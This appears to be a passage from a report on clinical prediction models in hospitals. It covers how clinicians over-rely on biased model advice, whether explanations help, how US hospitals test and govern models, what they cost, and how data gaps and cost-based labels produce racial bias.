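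A clinician who has seen only a few alerts can't judge a model well from personal experience. With a PPV of 20%, the chance that a doctor's first five alerts are all false is 0.8⁵, or about one in three, even if the model works as promised. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, describes cases in which trust fell sharply after errors even though performance was still within the expected range. A lucky start can have the opposite effect. Sendak and colleagues think Duke's staff may have trusted the model too much at first, before they adjusted.

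### What a biased model does to diagnosis

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested over-reliance directly. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and showed them descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was to be a cause. They saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, according to Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

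At random, about half of the clinicians also got explanations. These were heatmaps marking the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy | Change in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
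| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy about four times as much as the standard model raised it. At these rates, clinicians without heatmaps would gain nothing overall from AI if about one prediction in five were biased. The heatmaps should have revealed the problem, since some of them highlighted low bone density, which is common in old age and irrelevant to diagnosing pneumonia. But they recovered only 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, and the confidence interval (−2.7 to 7.2) includes both no effect and a moderate benefit. The study is therefore better evidence that heatmaps are an inadequate safeguard than that they are useless.

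Many participants may not have known what to look for. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. They were also judging written cases, so they couldn't check the AI by examining the patient, as the TREWS doctors would have done.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from following wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong, while very experienced readers went from 82% to 46%. A real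 product might be wrong less often, so these figures don't show how much harm to expect in practice.

### Commands and descriptions

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, studied whether the wording of the advice matters. They asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. They told participants to send either medical help or the police, and to choose the police only if they thought the man might become violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described him as African-American or white, and whether it said he was Muslim.

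One group got no advice. The other four got advice from a biased or an unbiased language model, worded either as a command ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a description (the model had flagged the call for risk of violence). The biased model was much more likely to suggest calling the police for African-American and Muslim men. The table gives the odds ratios for clinicians' decisions to call the police. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment, and a higher ratio means clinicians called the police more often for that group of men.

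| Advice | African-American compared with white men | Muslim men compared with men of unstated religion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 (0.60 to 1.17) | 0.85 (0.60 to 1.20) |
| Unbiased command | 0.72 (0.50 to 1.04) | 0.98 (0.67 to 1.44) |
| Biased command | 1.54 (1.06 to 2.25) | 1.49 (1.01 to 2.21) |
| Unbiased description | 0.99 (0.69 to 1.41) | 1.01 (0.70 to 1.47) |
| Biased description | 1.12 (0.76 to 1.65) | 0.79 (0.53 to 1.18) |

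Clinicians treated the groups similarly until they received commands from a biased model. Non-experts responded in much the same way, so clinical training didn't noticeably help. The intervals for biased commands and biased descriptive flags overlap, especially for race, so these ratios alone don't prove that the wording caused the difference. There is stronger evidence that the wording changed how closely clinicians followed the model. A biased command to call the police increased the odds that they would do so (odds ratio 2.8, 1.8 to 4.4), whereas a biased flag had no detectable effect (0.87, 0.57 to 1.33).

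Clinicians were also less likely to follow good advice when it was worded as a description rather than a command. With the unbiased model, the odds ratio for following a suggestion to call the police was 2.7 for commands and 1.6 for descriptions. It also isn't clear that descriptions helped clinicians recognise bias. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have ignored the biased flags because there were too many of them. Clinicians might be less suspicious of a model that was biased against one group but raised a normal number of flags overall.

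Most clinical prediction models only give a score or a flag, but a hospital protocol can require staff to respond to it with a particular treatment. Scientific American reports that at a hospital in Nevada, a sepsis flag led the charge nurse to tell Adam Hart, another nurse, to start intravenous fluids for an elderly woman with very low blood pressure. Hart saw that she had a dialysis catheter, which meant that her kidneys might not cope and the fluid could end up in her lungs. He warned the charge nurse, who told him to do it anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. Fixed protocols get staff to respond promptly, but they can also make it harder to overrule a wrong alert. A hospital could reduce this risk by requiring an urgent assessment after an alert and leaving the choice of treatment to whoever examines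 the patient.

### Does reliance depend on the patient?

In the experiment by Adam and colleagues, clinicians treated patients unequally because they followed a biased model. Clinicians could also treat patients unequally by following a fair model more readily for some than for others. The groups that got unbiased advice showed no significant disparity, which is mildly reassuring. But the summaries stated race and religion openly, and Adam and colleagues acknowledge that a name, an accent or a photograph might have brought out biases that the text did not. There is even less evidence from real wards, although the CONCERN trial, discussed later, recorded whether clinicians opened its scores equally often for different patients.

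Errors of omission can also widen a gap between groups of patients, even when clinicians aren't prejudiced. Suppose 50 patients in each of two groups will deteriorate, and a model flags 40 in the first group and 30 in the second. If staff respond to every alert and notice half of the patients the model misses, they reach 45 patients in the first group and 40 in the second. If the lack of an alert reassures them, so that they notice only a fifth of the missed patients, they reach 42 and 34. The gap grows from five patients to eight because the model misses more patients in the second group, which therefore depends more on staff noticing deterioration themselves.

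### Which mistake is more common?

Recent experiments disagree on whether clinicians rely on AI too much or too little. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. It contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied more on correct than incorrect advice but relied little on AI overall. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites 2026 work by Cabitza and colleagues on second-opinion systems, in which ignoring good advice was more common and more consequential than following bad advice.

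The difference may lie in the people and the task. Dermatologists looking at skin images can fall back on their own expertise. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports that non-specialists and trainees agree with wrong advice more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to check. Senior emergency doctors could therefore rely too little on the same model that new staff on a night shift follow too readily.

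A hospital can learn more about whether staff ignore a model or follow it too readily by counting what they do than by surveying their trust in it. Useful counts include how often staff act on true alerts, give unnecessary treatment after false ones, and miss patients the model didn't flag. A survey of trust would not settle the question. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites research by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians expressed scepticism about AI advice and relied on it anyway.

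### Do explanations build warranted trust?

An explanation of a model's prediction might list the measurements that raised a patient's score or highlight part of an image. To build warranted trust, it has to make clinicians more likely to accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. An explanation that only makes them more likely to accept any advice would help when the model is right but do harm when it is wrong.

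Some evidence suggests that explanations help. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* describes a study by Prinster and colleagues (2024) in which explanations that pointed to features of the particular X-ray improved radiologists' accuracy more than explanations that compared it with typical examples. It also cites a study in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and did not significantly help experts. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, the standard model with heatmaps gave the highest accuracy of the four AI conditions, but it was only 1.5 points higher than with the standard model alone.

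Other results suggest that AI predictions improve clinicians' accuracy more than the explanations added to them. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when the researchers added explanations, but the second increase was not statistically significant.

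Explanations are least useful for helping people spot a model's errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice based on several types of data, explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) similarly concludes from clinical studies that almost all types of explanation change how much weight clinicians give to advice, but do not necessarily help them tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

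Sendak and colleagues argue that clinicians don't need to understand a model. Doctors use blood tests every day without knowing how the laboratory produces the results, and medicine does not fully understand sepsis itself. Duke's team instead tried to earn trust by testing the model on local patients, presenting its failures as well as its successes at staff meetings, and writing a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, similar to a drug label, that stated where not to use it. An outside board monitored safety, and the team discussed in advance switching the system off if care did not improve.

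The comparison with blood tests is only partly convincing. Regulators make sure that laboratory tests are reliable, whereas the same sepsis model can have very different accuracy at two hospitals. Local testing like Duke's is therefore essential, but it doesn't help a doctor decide whether the model is wrong about a particular patient. Sendak and colleagues accept that clinical decisions need reasons even if model outputs don't. At Duke, nurses supplied those reasons from the chart. They couldn't explain the score, but they could tell the doctor about the patient's cough, laboratory results and treatment so far.

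This may also explain why clinicians seem to disagree about how much explanation they want. The TREWS users didn't think understanding the model's calculations would change their decisions, and they rarely had time to look at the display of which inputs mattered most. But Beebe, the nurse at UC Davis, wanted to know why an alert had gone off, and Suchi Saria, one of the developers of TREWS, told Scientific American that nobody will use a tool that is "unintelligible". If an alert shows that a patient's blood pressure has fallen and their lactate has risen, a nurse has something to check at the bedside. With a heatmap, a clinician has to work out whether the model's reasoning was sound, which is much harder.

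### Other ways to prevent over-reliance

Hospitals can ask clinicians to record their own assessment before they see the model's output. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* notes that designs that force people to think in this way can help but make a system less convenient. They also suit diagnosis better than early warning, where clinicians often go to the patient because of the alert. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) recommends training clinicians with deliberately wrong advice and having them pause to think whenever the model's output conflicts with their examination. Such training would at least have warned the participants in Jabbour and colleagues' study that a model can be biased.

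Another approach is to use the model's predictions only when they are certain enough and leave the other cases to doctors. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (2023) tested this on chest X-rays for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. The model was more accurate on easy X-rays, and doctors were more accurate on difficult ones. Using the model first and sending uncertain cases to doctors therefore did better than either alone. This depends on reliable estimates of the model's uncertainty, and a biased model can assign high confidence to wrong predictions. An early warning system that used this approach would also have to show staff when a patient's prediction was uncertain, because they could mistake the lack of an alert for low risk.

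## How hospitals choose, pay for and oversee models

Clinicians can question individual predictions, but other people have already decided which models the hospital runs and whether anyone tests them on its own patients. How carefully they decide depends heavily on what the hospital can afford.

### How many hospitals test their models

The main national figures come from the American Hospital Association's annual survey of hospital technology. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 survey in *Health Affairs* in 2025. McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy*, reports that 65% of the 2,425 acute-care hospitals in the analysis used predictive models. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had tested their models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias.

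Of the hospitals that used models, 92% used them to predict how inpatients would fare and 79% to find high-risk outpatients. They also used models for scheduling (51%), treatment recommendations (44%), billing (36%) and monitoring patients' health (34%). Most hospitals (79%) got models from their EHR vendor, 59% from another company and 54% from their own staff. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that 24% relied on the EHR vendor alone.

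Hospitals were less likely to test their models if they had not built any themselves, had low operating margins or did not belong to a larger health system. Testing was also less common among hospitals that used models for outpatient follow-up or billing than among those that used them for inpatient risk. Nong and colleagues suspect that hospitals wrongly think of administrative models as low-risk. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* describes an EHR tool at the University of California, San Francisco, that predicted who would miss an appointment, partly from ethnicity, financial class and body mass index, and double-booked those patients' slots. If both patients came, each got less time with the clinician. The health system decided instead to offer likely no-shows flexible times, telehealth visits and help with transport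 or childcare.

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a federal brief based on the same survey, separates hospitals that tested all or most of their models from those that tested only some or a few. The 61% and 44% are not the shares of hospitals that do any testing.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals using predictive models in the EHR | 66% | 71% |
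| Of these, tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested some or a few for accuracy | 17% | 11% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Tested some or a few for bias | 29% | 17% |
| Monitored or evaluated all or most models after launch | Not asked | 58% |

Nong's figures closely match the "all or most" rows. Many of the hospitals that seem not to test had therefore probably tested at least one model. The share of hospitals doing any testing hardly changed in 2024, but hospitals were testing more of their models.

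Hospitals reported these answers themselves, usually through the chief information officer, and the answers don't measure how well the hospitals tested their models. A hospital that once compared false-alarm rates by race can give the same answer as one that does so every quarter. In 2024, 21% of respondents didn't know whether their hospital had tested its models for bias.

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 69% of hospitals used predictive models in 2025. The survey questions had changed, so this doesn't show a fall from the earlier 71%. The association now asks separately about AI inside and outside the EHR, and the researchers counted hospitals that didn't know as non-users. By that measure, 57% had predictive models inside the EHR. More hospitals (77%) used generative AI, most commonly to write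 clinical notes from recorded conversations. The researchers did not report on testing, so the 2024 figures on testing are the latest available.

### From request to retirement

Hospitals organise oversight differently, but a typical model goes through seven steps. At each one, somebody could ask a question about fairness.

| Step | Who typically decides | A fairness question to ask |
|---|---|---|
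| Request | Department head | Which patients gain or lose from what the score triggers? |
| Review | Committee for AI or clinical decision support | Is the model predicting the right thing for every group? |
| Procurement | Senior executive, with lawyers and IT staff | Will the vendor share results for each group? |
| Local testing | Data scientists, if the hospital has any | Does the model miss more patients in some groups here? |
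| Go-live | Department leaders and the committee | Will staff respond equally to every flagged patient? |
| Monitoring | Quality or IT staff, sometimes the vendor | Have the gaps between groups grown? |
| Retirement | Committee or executive | How large a gap would make us switch the model off? |

Chang and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals held more than one person or body accountable for evaluating models. Two-thirds had a committee specifically for predictive models, 60% named department leaders and 55% a senior executive. The brief compares this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check the bank's models, but those three groups have separate jobs. If a hospital makes several bodies accountable without dividing the work, each can assume that another has checked for bias.

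Fairness checks can be skipped at procurement because a model that comes with the hospital's EHR may not need a separate purchase. Without a purchase, nobody negotiates with the vendor, and the hospital can start using the model without asking how it performs in different groups. Checks can also stop after launch. The survey covers bias testing and monitoring in separate questions, so a hospital that tested for bias once and now monitors only the overall AUROC can answer yes to both.

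Even well-funded hospitals find it difficult to compare products before buying them. A Yale study of six early warning systems, described in Scientific American, took several days on a supercomputer and found huge differences in performance. Most hospitals could not repeat the study, and Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former president of the American Medical Association, says there is no standard for evaluating such models.

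Hospitals also need to plan for retiring a model. Cheney, an editor at the trade publication HealthLeaders, reports that MetroHealth uses multidisciplinary teams to check its AI tools and advises other health systems to be prepared to stop using one. UC Davis stopped using the BioButton sensor. Staff may build their routines around a model, so stopping is easier if the hospital has agreed in advance what result would justify it.

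### How far equity enters the decisions

*Equity and AI Governance at Academic Medical Centers* (2024) reports interviews with 17 informatics and data leaders at 13 centres, held between October 2022 and January 2023. The interviewers left questions about inequity until the end to see whether participants would raise it themselves. Participants from nine centres mentioned concerns about equity or bias, but only four centres had made either a priority in governing models. The priority usually came from one person's interest rather than from the centre's rules, so it could easily disappear if that person left.

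Most people who discussed equity treated it as a property of the model and asked about the training data, the predictors and the performance in each racial group. Fewer asked what the hospital would do with the score. One of them, who had reviewed a model for missed appointments, was less worried about the race variable than about which patients the model would flag. Patients who miss appointments include those who use a wheelchair or have no transport, so double-booking would burden the people least able to cope with it, even if the model were accurate and had equal error rates.

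Data scientists at one centre checked the model's inputs for stand-ins for race, such as zip codes. If the model performed badly in one group, they had to find out whether the cause was a real difference in health or worse care.

The interviews are few and four years old, and attention to AI bias has grown since. But academic centres have more staff for this work than most hospitals, and even they did not have enough. One participant's centre had about half of a statistician's time for evaluating models.

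### What a model costs

Few estimates of what a model costs have been published. Sendak, Gulamali and Balu (2024), in *Comment on “The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Care Spending”*, cite their Duke team's 2017 estimate of nearly $220,000 to implement one model at one institution. In *Machine Learning in Health Care*, the same figure covers the development, validation and integration of a tool that identifies patients at high risk of needing dialysis. Much of the work is turning raw records into usable inputs, and each new site has to repeat this step because hospitals customise their EHRs so heavily.

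The Duke team also estimates that repeating this work at every US hospital would cost nearly $40 million. At $220,000 per hospital, that would pay for only about 180 hospitals. Repeating it at all 6,175 hospitals that the American Hospital Association sent its 2025 survey to would cost about $1.4 billion.

Maintaining models costs extra, mostly in salaries. TechTarget's *The cost of AI in healthcare explained* puts typical annual pay at about $200,000 for an AI director, $121,000 for a project manager, $106,000 for a data scientist and $80,000 to $120,000 for an AI ethicist. A team with one of each would cost at least $500,000 a year. That is $25,000 per model for a team that maintains 20 models, but $250,000 per model for a small hospital with two, which in practice would do without the team. Neither figure includes pay for the nurses who respond to alerts, which for an early warning system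 may well exceed the cost of the software.

Hospitals often can't recover this money. *Why AI is good for our health but may hurt our wallets* (2024) points out that most AI tools add to the technology budget without bringing in new revenue. The Duke team explains that a model's financial effect depends heavily on how insurers pay. A model that prevents sepsis can lose a hospital money under fee-for-service, where hospitals earn more by treating more, but save money under value-based contracts, which reward good results or lower spending. The team thinks only models that improve operations, such as moving patients through the emergency department faster, consistently pay off under fee-for-service.

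Among hospitals that used predictive models, the share using them for billing rose from 36% in 2023 to 61% in 2024, and the share using them for scheduling rose from 51% to 67%. The share using them to predict inpatient risk stayed about level. In 2025, hospitals with value-based contracts were 6 percentage points more likely to use predictive models, after adjustment for other characteristics. Hospitals that used models for billing were less likely to test them in 2023, so the fastest-growing use may also get the least scrutiny.

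### Which hospitals fall behind

Chang and colleagues break down the 2024 figures by type of hospital. The last two columns give the share of users that had tested all or most of their models.

| | Use models | Tested for accuracy | Tested for bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% |
| Urban | 81% | 75% | 61% |
| Rural | 56% | 60% | 50% |
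| At least 400 beds | 96% | 74% | 61% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% |
| EHR from the market leader, Epic | 90% | 80% | 64% |
| EHR from another vendor | 50% | 52% | 45% |

The widest gap is between hospitals in a system and independent ones. A system can spread the cost of its committee and data scientists across its hospitals, and it can connect a model once for all of them if they share an EHR. An independent hospital has to pay for everything itself or rely on the vendor. One participant in the academic-centre interviews said of smaller hospitals that "typically they just take the vendor package", and another described a community hospital that used its EHR's tools without evaluating or adjusting them locally.

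In Richwine and colleagues' adjusted analysis of the 2025 survey, hospitals in a system were 24 percentage points more likely than independent ones to use predictive models. Epic customers were 21 points more likely than other vendors' customers, and hospitals with the highest operating margins were 13 points more likely than the rest. Rural location by itself made almost no difference, although critical access hospitals, which are very small and usually remote, were 8 points less likely to use models. Rural hospitals therefore seem to lag mainly because they are more often small, independent or short of money.

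Whether safety-net hospitals use predictive models less than other hospitals depends on how "safety-net" is defined. Hospitals in the most deprived areas were 6 percentage points less likely to use them, while those with the most uncompensated care were 4 points more likely. A high share of Medicaid patients made no clear difference. Some safety-net hospitals, such as MetroHealth, belong to large organisations with their own experts. The survey shows only whether a hospital has a model, and a poorly funded hospital may have one but lack the staff to test it or respond to its alerts.

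Patients can lose out if their hospital has no useful model or has one that nobody has tested there. The 2024 figures give a rough idea of how common each situation is. Of every 100 independent hospitals, 63 use no predictive models, 26 use them without having tested most of them for bias, and 11 use them and have tested most. For hospitals in systems, the numbers are 14, 33 and 53. Hospitals in systems are slightly more likely to use models without having tested most of them for bias, because far more of these hospitals use models at all.

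Lack of access to a model matters only if the model would have helped. A rural hospital that never bought the first version of Epic's sepsis model probably lost little. Being unable to afford a programme like Kaiser's could be a serious loss, but buying a model without the nurses who are part of that programme would not make up for it.

Using a model without testing it locally can do harm because settings that work elsewhere may not suit local patients. For example, a hospital like Michigan that copied Emory's much higher threshold for Epic's second sepsis model would miss many more cases and might never find out. Small hospitals also have few patients with each outcome, so even those willing to test a model may be unable to measure its performance in separate racial groups.

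Outside help could reduce both problems. Nong suggests support like the regional centres that the federal government set up to help practices and hospitals adopt EHRs. UC San Diego's *Epic plans to launch AI validation software for healthcare organizations to test* describes planned software that would let hospitals test and monitor models on their own data. This should make testing cheaper for Epic's customers, but they already test more than other hospitals do, and they would be using Epic's software to check Epic's models.

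### What the frameworks ask of a hospital

The most detailed instructions are in *Development and preliminary testing of Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)* (Kim, Hasan and colleagues, 2023), from the Health AI Partnership, a network that Duke launched to help hospitals adopt AI. Kim, Hasan and colleagues wrote HEAAL because the partnership had interviewed 89 people, including 13 experts on AI ethics and bias, and found no agreement on how to assess a model's effect on equity. HEAAL covers accountability, fairness, fitness for purpose, reliability and transparency at eight decision points in a model's life. A hospital follows 37 procedures for an existing model or 34 for a new one, and each procedure lists the people and data it needs.

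Duke staff tested two drafts of HEAAL on a model that predicts sepsis in children. In the first, they kept repeating similar analyses under different headings, so HEAAL's developers rearranged the steps in the order a hospital would take them. The data scientists also wanted the instructions to say "seek approval from" a named person instead of "engage" them, to make clear who can stop a project. The project manager found the second draft useful for spotting gaps in the model, and manageable despite the substantial effort. But Duke has an experienced AI team and helped write HEAAL. A rural hospital with no data scientist could not carry out many of the analyses, even with clear instructions.

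The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, takes a much less demanding approach. In June 2025, it announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit founded by clinicians, to spread good practice to more than 80% of US healthcare organisations (Joint Commission, 2025). The two organisations' guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, recommends that hospitals put someone with technical expertise in charge of AI, update the board regularly and tell patients when AI directly affects their care. It also recommends that they check tools that influence clinical decisions more often than administrative ones, and report AI-related safety events confidentially to an independent organisation so that others can learn from them.

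Before buying a model, a hospital should ask the vendor how it tested the model, how it evaluated bias, and whether it will adjust or validate the model on a sample that represents local patients. The vendor's help with this last step could be especially useful to a hospital without data scientists. The guidance also advises hospitals to discuss who will monitor the model and how the vendor will report updates. Its suggested terms for data agreements limit what the vendor may do with patient data, ban attempts to re-identify patients, and let the hospital audit the vendor and impose penalties.

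This guidance is non-binding, as Yoo, Ratican and colleagues point out in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*. In 2026, CHAI published playbooks that turn the guidance into more practical steps, and the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* explains that the certification covers a hospital's oversight and does not validate any particular model. A certified hospital could still run a model that works badly for some of its patients, although the hospital's monitoring should reveal this.

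The commission deliberately kept the requirements flexible. William Walders, its chief digital officer, told Healthcare Dive that an early draft set stricter rules about who should sit on the governing body, but that in a small hospital the chief operating officer may also be the person who fixes the boiler. The flexibility makes certification more realistic for poor hospitals, but it also means that a certificate may represent quite different amounts of checking at different hospitals.

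The newest proposal, Runquist's *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI* (JMIR AI, November 2026), is more specific about racial bias and assigns particular decisions to particular hospital leaders. It provides an equity audit checklist for use before procurement, sample contract clauses, criteria for deciding whether a model should keep race or ancestry as a variable, and a tiered version for small and safety-net systems. Auditing before procurement makes sense because a hospital has more bargaining power before it signs a contract than after it finds a problem. But a small hospital may have little power even then, and a vendor with thousands of customers could refuse its clauses. Contracts can be more important where the law requires less of vendors, and Runquist considers how well the proposals would work as federal requirements narrow.

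There is little evidence yet that any of these frameworks changes what hospitals do. HEAAL's published tests looked at whether staff could use it, and *Empowering US healthcare delivery organizations* invites other hospitals to try it and send feedback. Runquist's article is a viewpoint and does not test its tools in a hospital. In July, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey system, became the first to earn the Joint Commission's certification, but Hughes (2026) reports in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification* that it had already been refining its AI governance for years. The certification may mostly have recognised work that the system would have done anyway.

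The rise in bias testing between 2023 and 2024 can't be due to the Joint Commission's guidance, which came out a year later. To find out whether certification helps, researchers could compare how many models hospitals test for bias before and after certification, and check whether the hospitals then change or retire any of those models.

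## How unfairness enters through the data and the outcome being predicted

A hospital tests a model for bias by comparing its predictions with the hospital's records. This works only if the records are equally complete and accurate for every group. But some patients hardly appear in them, some devices measure certain patients less accurately, and doctors may never test for an illness that a patient has. A model can pass the test despite these problems, and even if the outcome it learns to predict differs from the one people care about.

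### Who appears in the data

Developers usually train a model to reduce its average error across all patients, so a group that makes up 2% of the data has very little influence on that average. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) describes a melanoma detector that matched a dermatologist's accuracy but was trained mostly on light skin. It is likely to do worse on dark skin. Some people are missing from the data entirely. Insurance claims leave out the uninsured, and hospital records leave out people who never reached a hospital.

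Small groups also make problems hard to detect. When Dutta and colleagues tested a sepsis model in the Boston area, only 36 of the 2,268 encounters in their "multiracial or other" category involved sepsis. The confidence interval for the AUROC in that group was 0.85 to 0.94, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 for white patients. The patient's race was unknown in 27,495 encounters, more than the 23,709 with Black patients. Runquist focuses on bias against Black patients because that is where there is the most evidence, and identifies gaps in the research on other groups.

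A model doesn't always perform worse for a smaller group. In the Boston data, the AUROC was 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for white patients, although there were nearly six times as many encounters with white patients. More data from a neglected group should help when there are too few examples, but it won't help if the measurements or recorded outcomes are wrong, because the model will learn the error more precisely.

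### What is measured

A pulse oximeter, a clip worn on the finger, estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. It tends to read too high on darker skin, so a patient can be short of oxygen while the reading looks normal. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI in sepsis care, warns that this error can carry into sepsis prediction models and make early detection less equal.

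An oximeter that reads too high can lower a patient's total on the pen-and-paper score NEWS2. On its standard scale, an oxygen saturation of 91% or lower scores three points, while 94% or 95% scores one. Suppose a patient has two points from fast breathing and a true saturation of 91%. The total should be 5, which triggers an urgent review. If the oximeter reads 94%, the total is 3, which is too low to trigger one. A nurse who trusts the reading may also see no need for supplemental oxygen, which would have added another two points.

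Machine learning does not automatically correct this. A model that predicts deaths could learn that a reading of 94% means a higher risk in some patients than in others, but only if its inputs distinguish those patients. If the outcome itself comes from the oximeter, the model can't learn this at all. For example, if the outcome is a measured saturation below 90%, a patient whose true level falls to 88% while the display shows 91% is recorded as not having had it, and a prediction of low risk for that patient would be counted as correct.

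### What is recorded

A missing test result can mean that the patient didn't need the test or that nobody thought to order it. *Potential source of bias in AI models* reports that developers commonly assume the result would have been normal and fill in a normal value. It also cites a 2017 evaluation in which 49 of 107 risk prediction tools based on electronic records did not account for missing data.

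Filling in normal values for missing tests is reasonable if doctors test everyone who needs testing. If they are slower to test some patients, those patients look healthier to the model than they are. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* describes a possible deadlock in which the model gives a low risk estimate because there are few test results, and the estimate reassures the doctor, who delays the tests that would have raised it. The paper treats this as a theoretical risk of sepsis models. Its own model made no more errors for non-white or Hispanic patients, or for patients who were not male.

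Gaps in a patient's history work in the same way. The problem list in the EHR records a patient's continuing conditions. Someone who has seen the same doctor for years probably has a fairly complete list, while someone who relies on emergency departments and free clinics may have an almost empty one. If both have heart failure and arrive with chest pain, a triage model that uses the problem list may receive the heart failure diagnosis for only one of them.

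Missing tests also distort the outcomes a model learns from, because an untested patient usually counts as healthy. Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups have an infection, and doctors test 80 in the first group and 60 in the second. Counting the untested patients as healthy would mislabel 20 infected patients in the first group and 40 in the second.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
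| Patients with the infection | 100 | 100 |
| Tested, so recorded as infected | 80 | 60 |
| Recorded cases that the model flags | 60 | 45 |
| Sensitivity in the hospital's statistics | 75% | 75% |
| True sensitivity, if the model misses the untested cases | 60% | 45% |

The model appears equally sensitive in both groups, but it is actually much less sensitive in the second. If it flagged some of the untested patients, the hospital would count them as false alarms. The University of Michigan's *Accounting for bias in medical data* describes an attempt to repair such data by estimating which untested patients were probably ill. Training only on tested patients is simpler, but the resulting model might be inaccurate for people who are less ill.

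### Cost as a stand-in for need

A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. If it differs systematically from the outcome people care about, the model has label bias. The best-known example comes from care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to choose patients.

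Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used commercial algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile. If it was above the 55th, the hospital asked the patient's primary care doctor to consider enrolling them.

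The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict their medical costs in the following year. Cost was a reasonable choice because sicker patients usually cost more, claims record costs well, and one aim of the programme was to save money. The Society of Actuaries had also judged ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

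But a patient's costs depend on how much care they get as well as on how ill they are. Two hypothetical patients, A and B, have the same four chronic conditions. A lives near a clinic and can take time off work. B has a two-hour bus journey and loses pay for every visit, so goes less often. The health system offers the programme to anyone with a predicted cost above $7,000.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
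|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 4 | 4 |
| Predicted cost next year | $8,000 | $6,200 |
| Actual cost next year | $8,000 | $6,200 |
| Offered the programme | Yes | No |

The algorithm predicts both patients' costs correctly, but B, who has more trouble getting care, is refused the help. The $1,800 difference is close to the real average: care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialist visits but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which suggests that some were getting care late. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss poverty, transport, distrust and discrimination as possible reasons, but did not measure how much each contributed.

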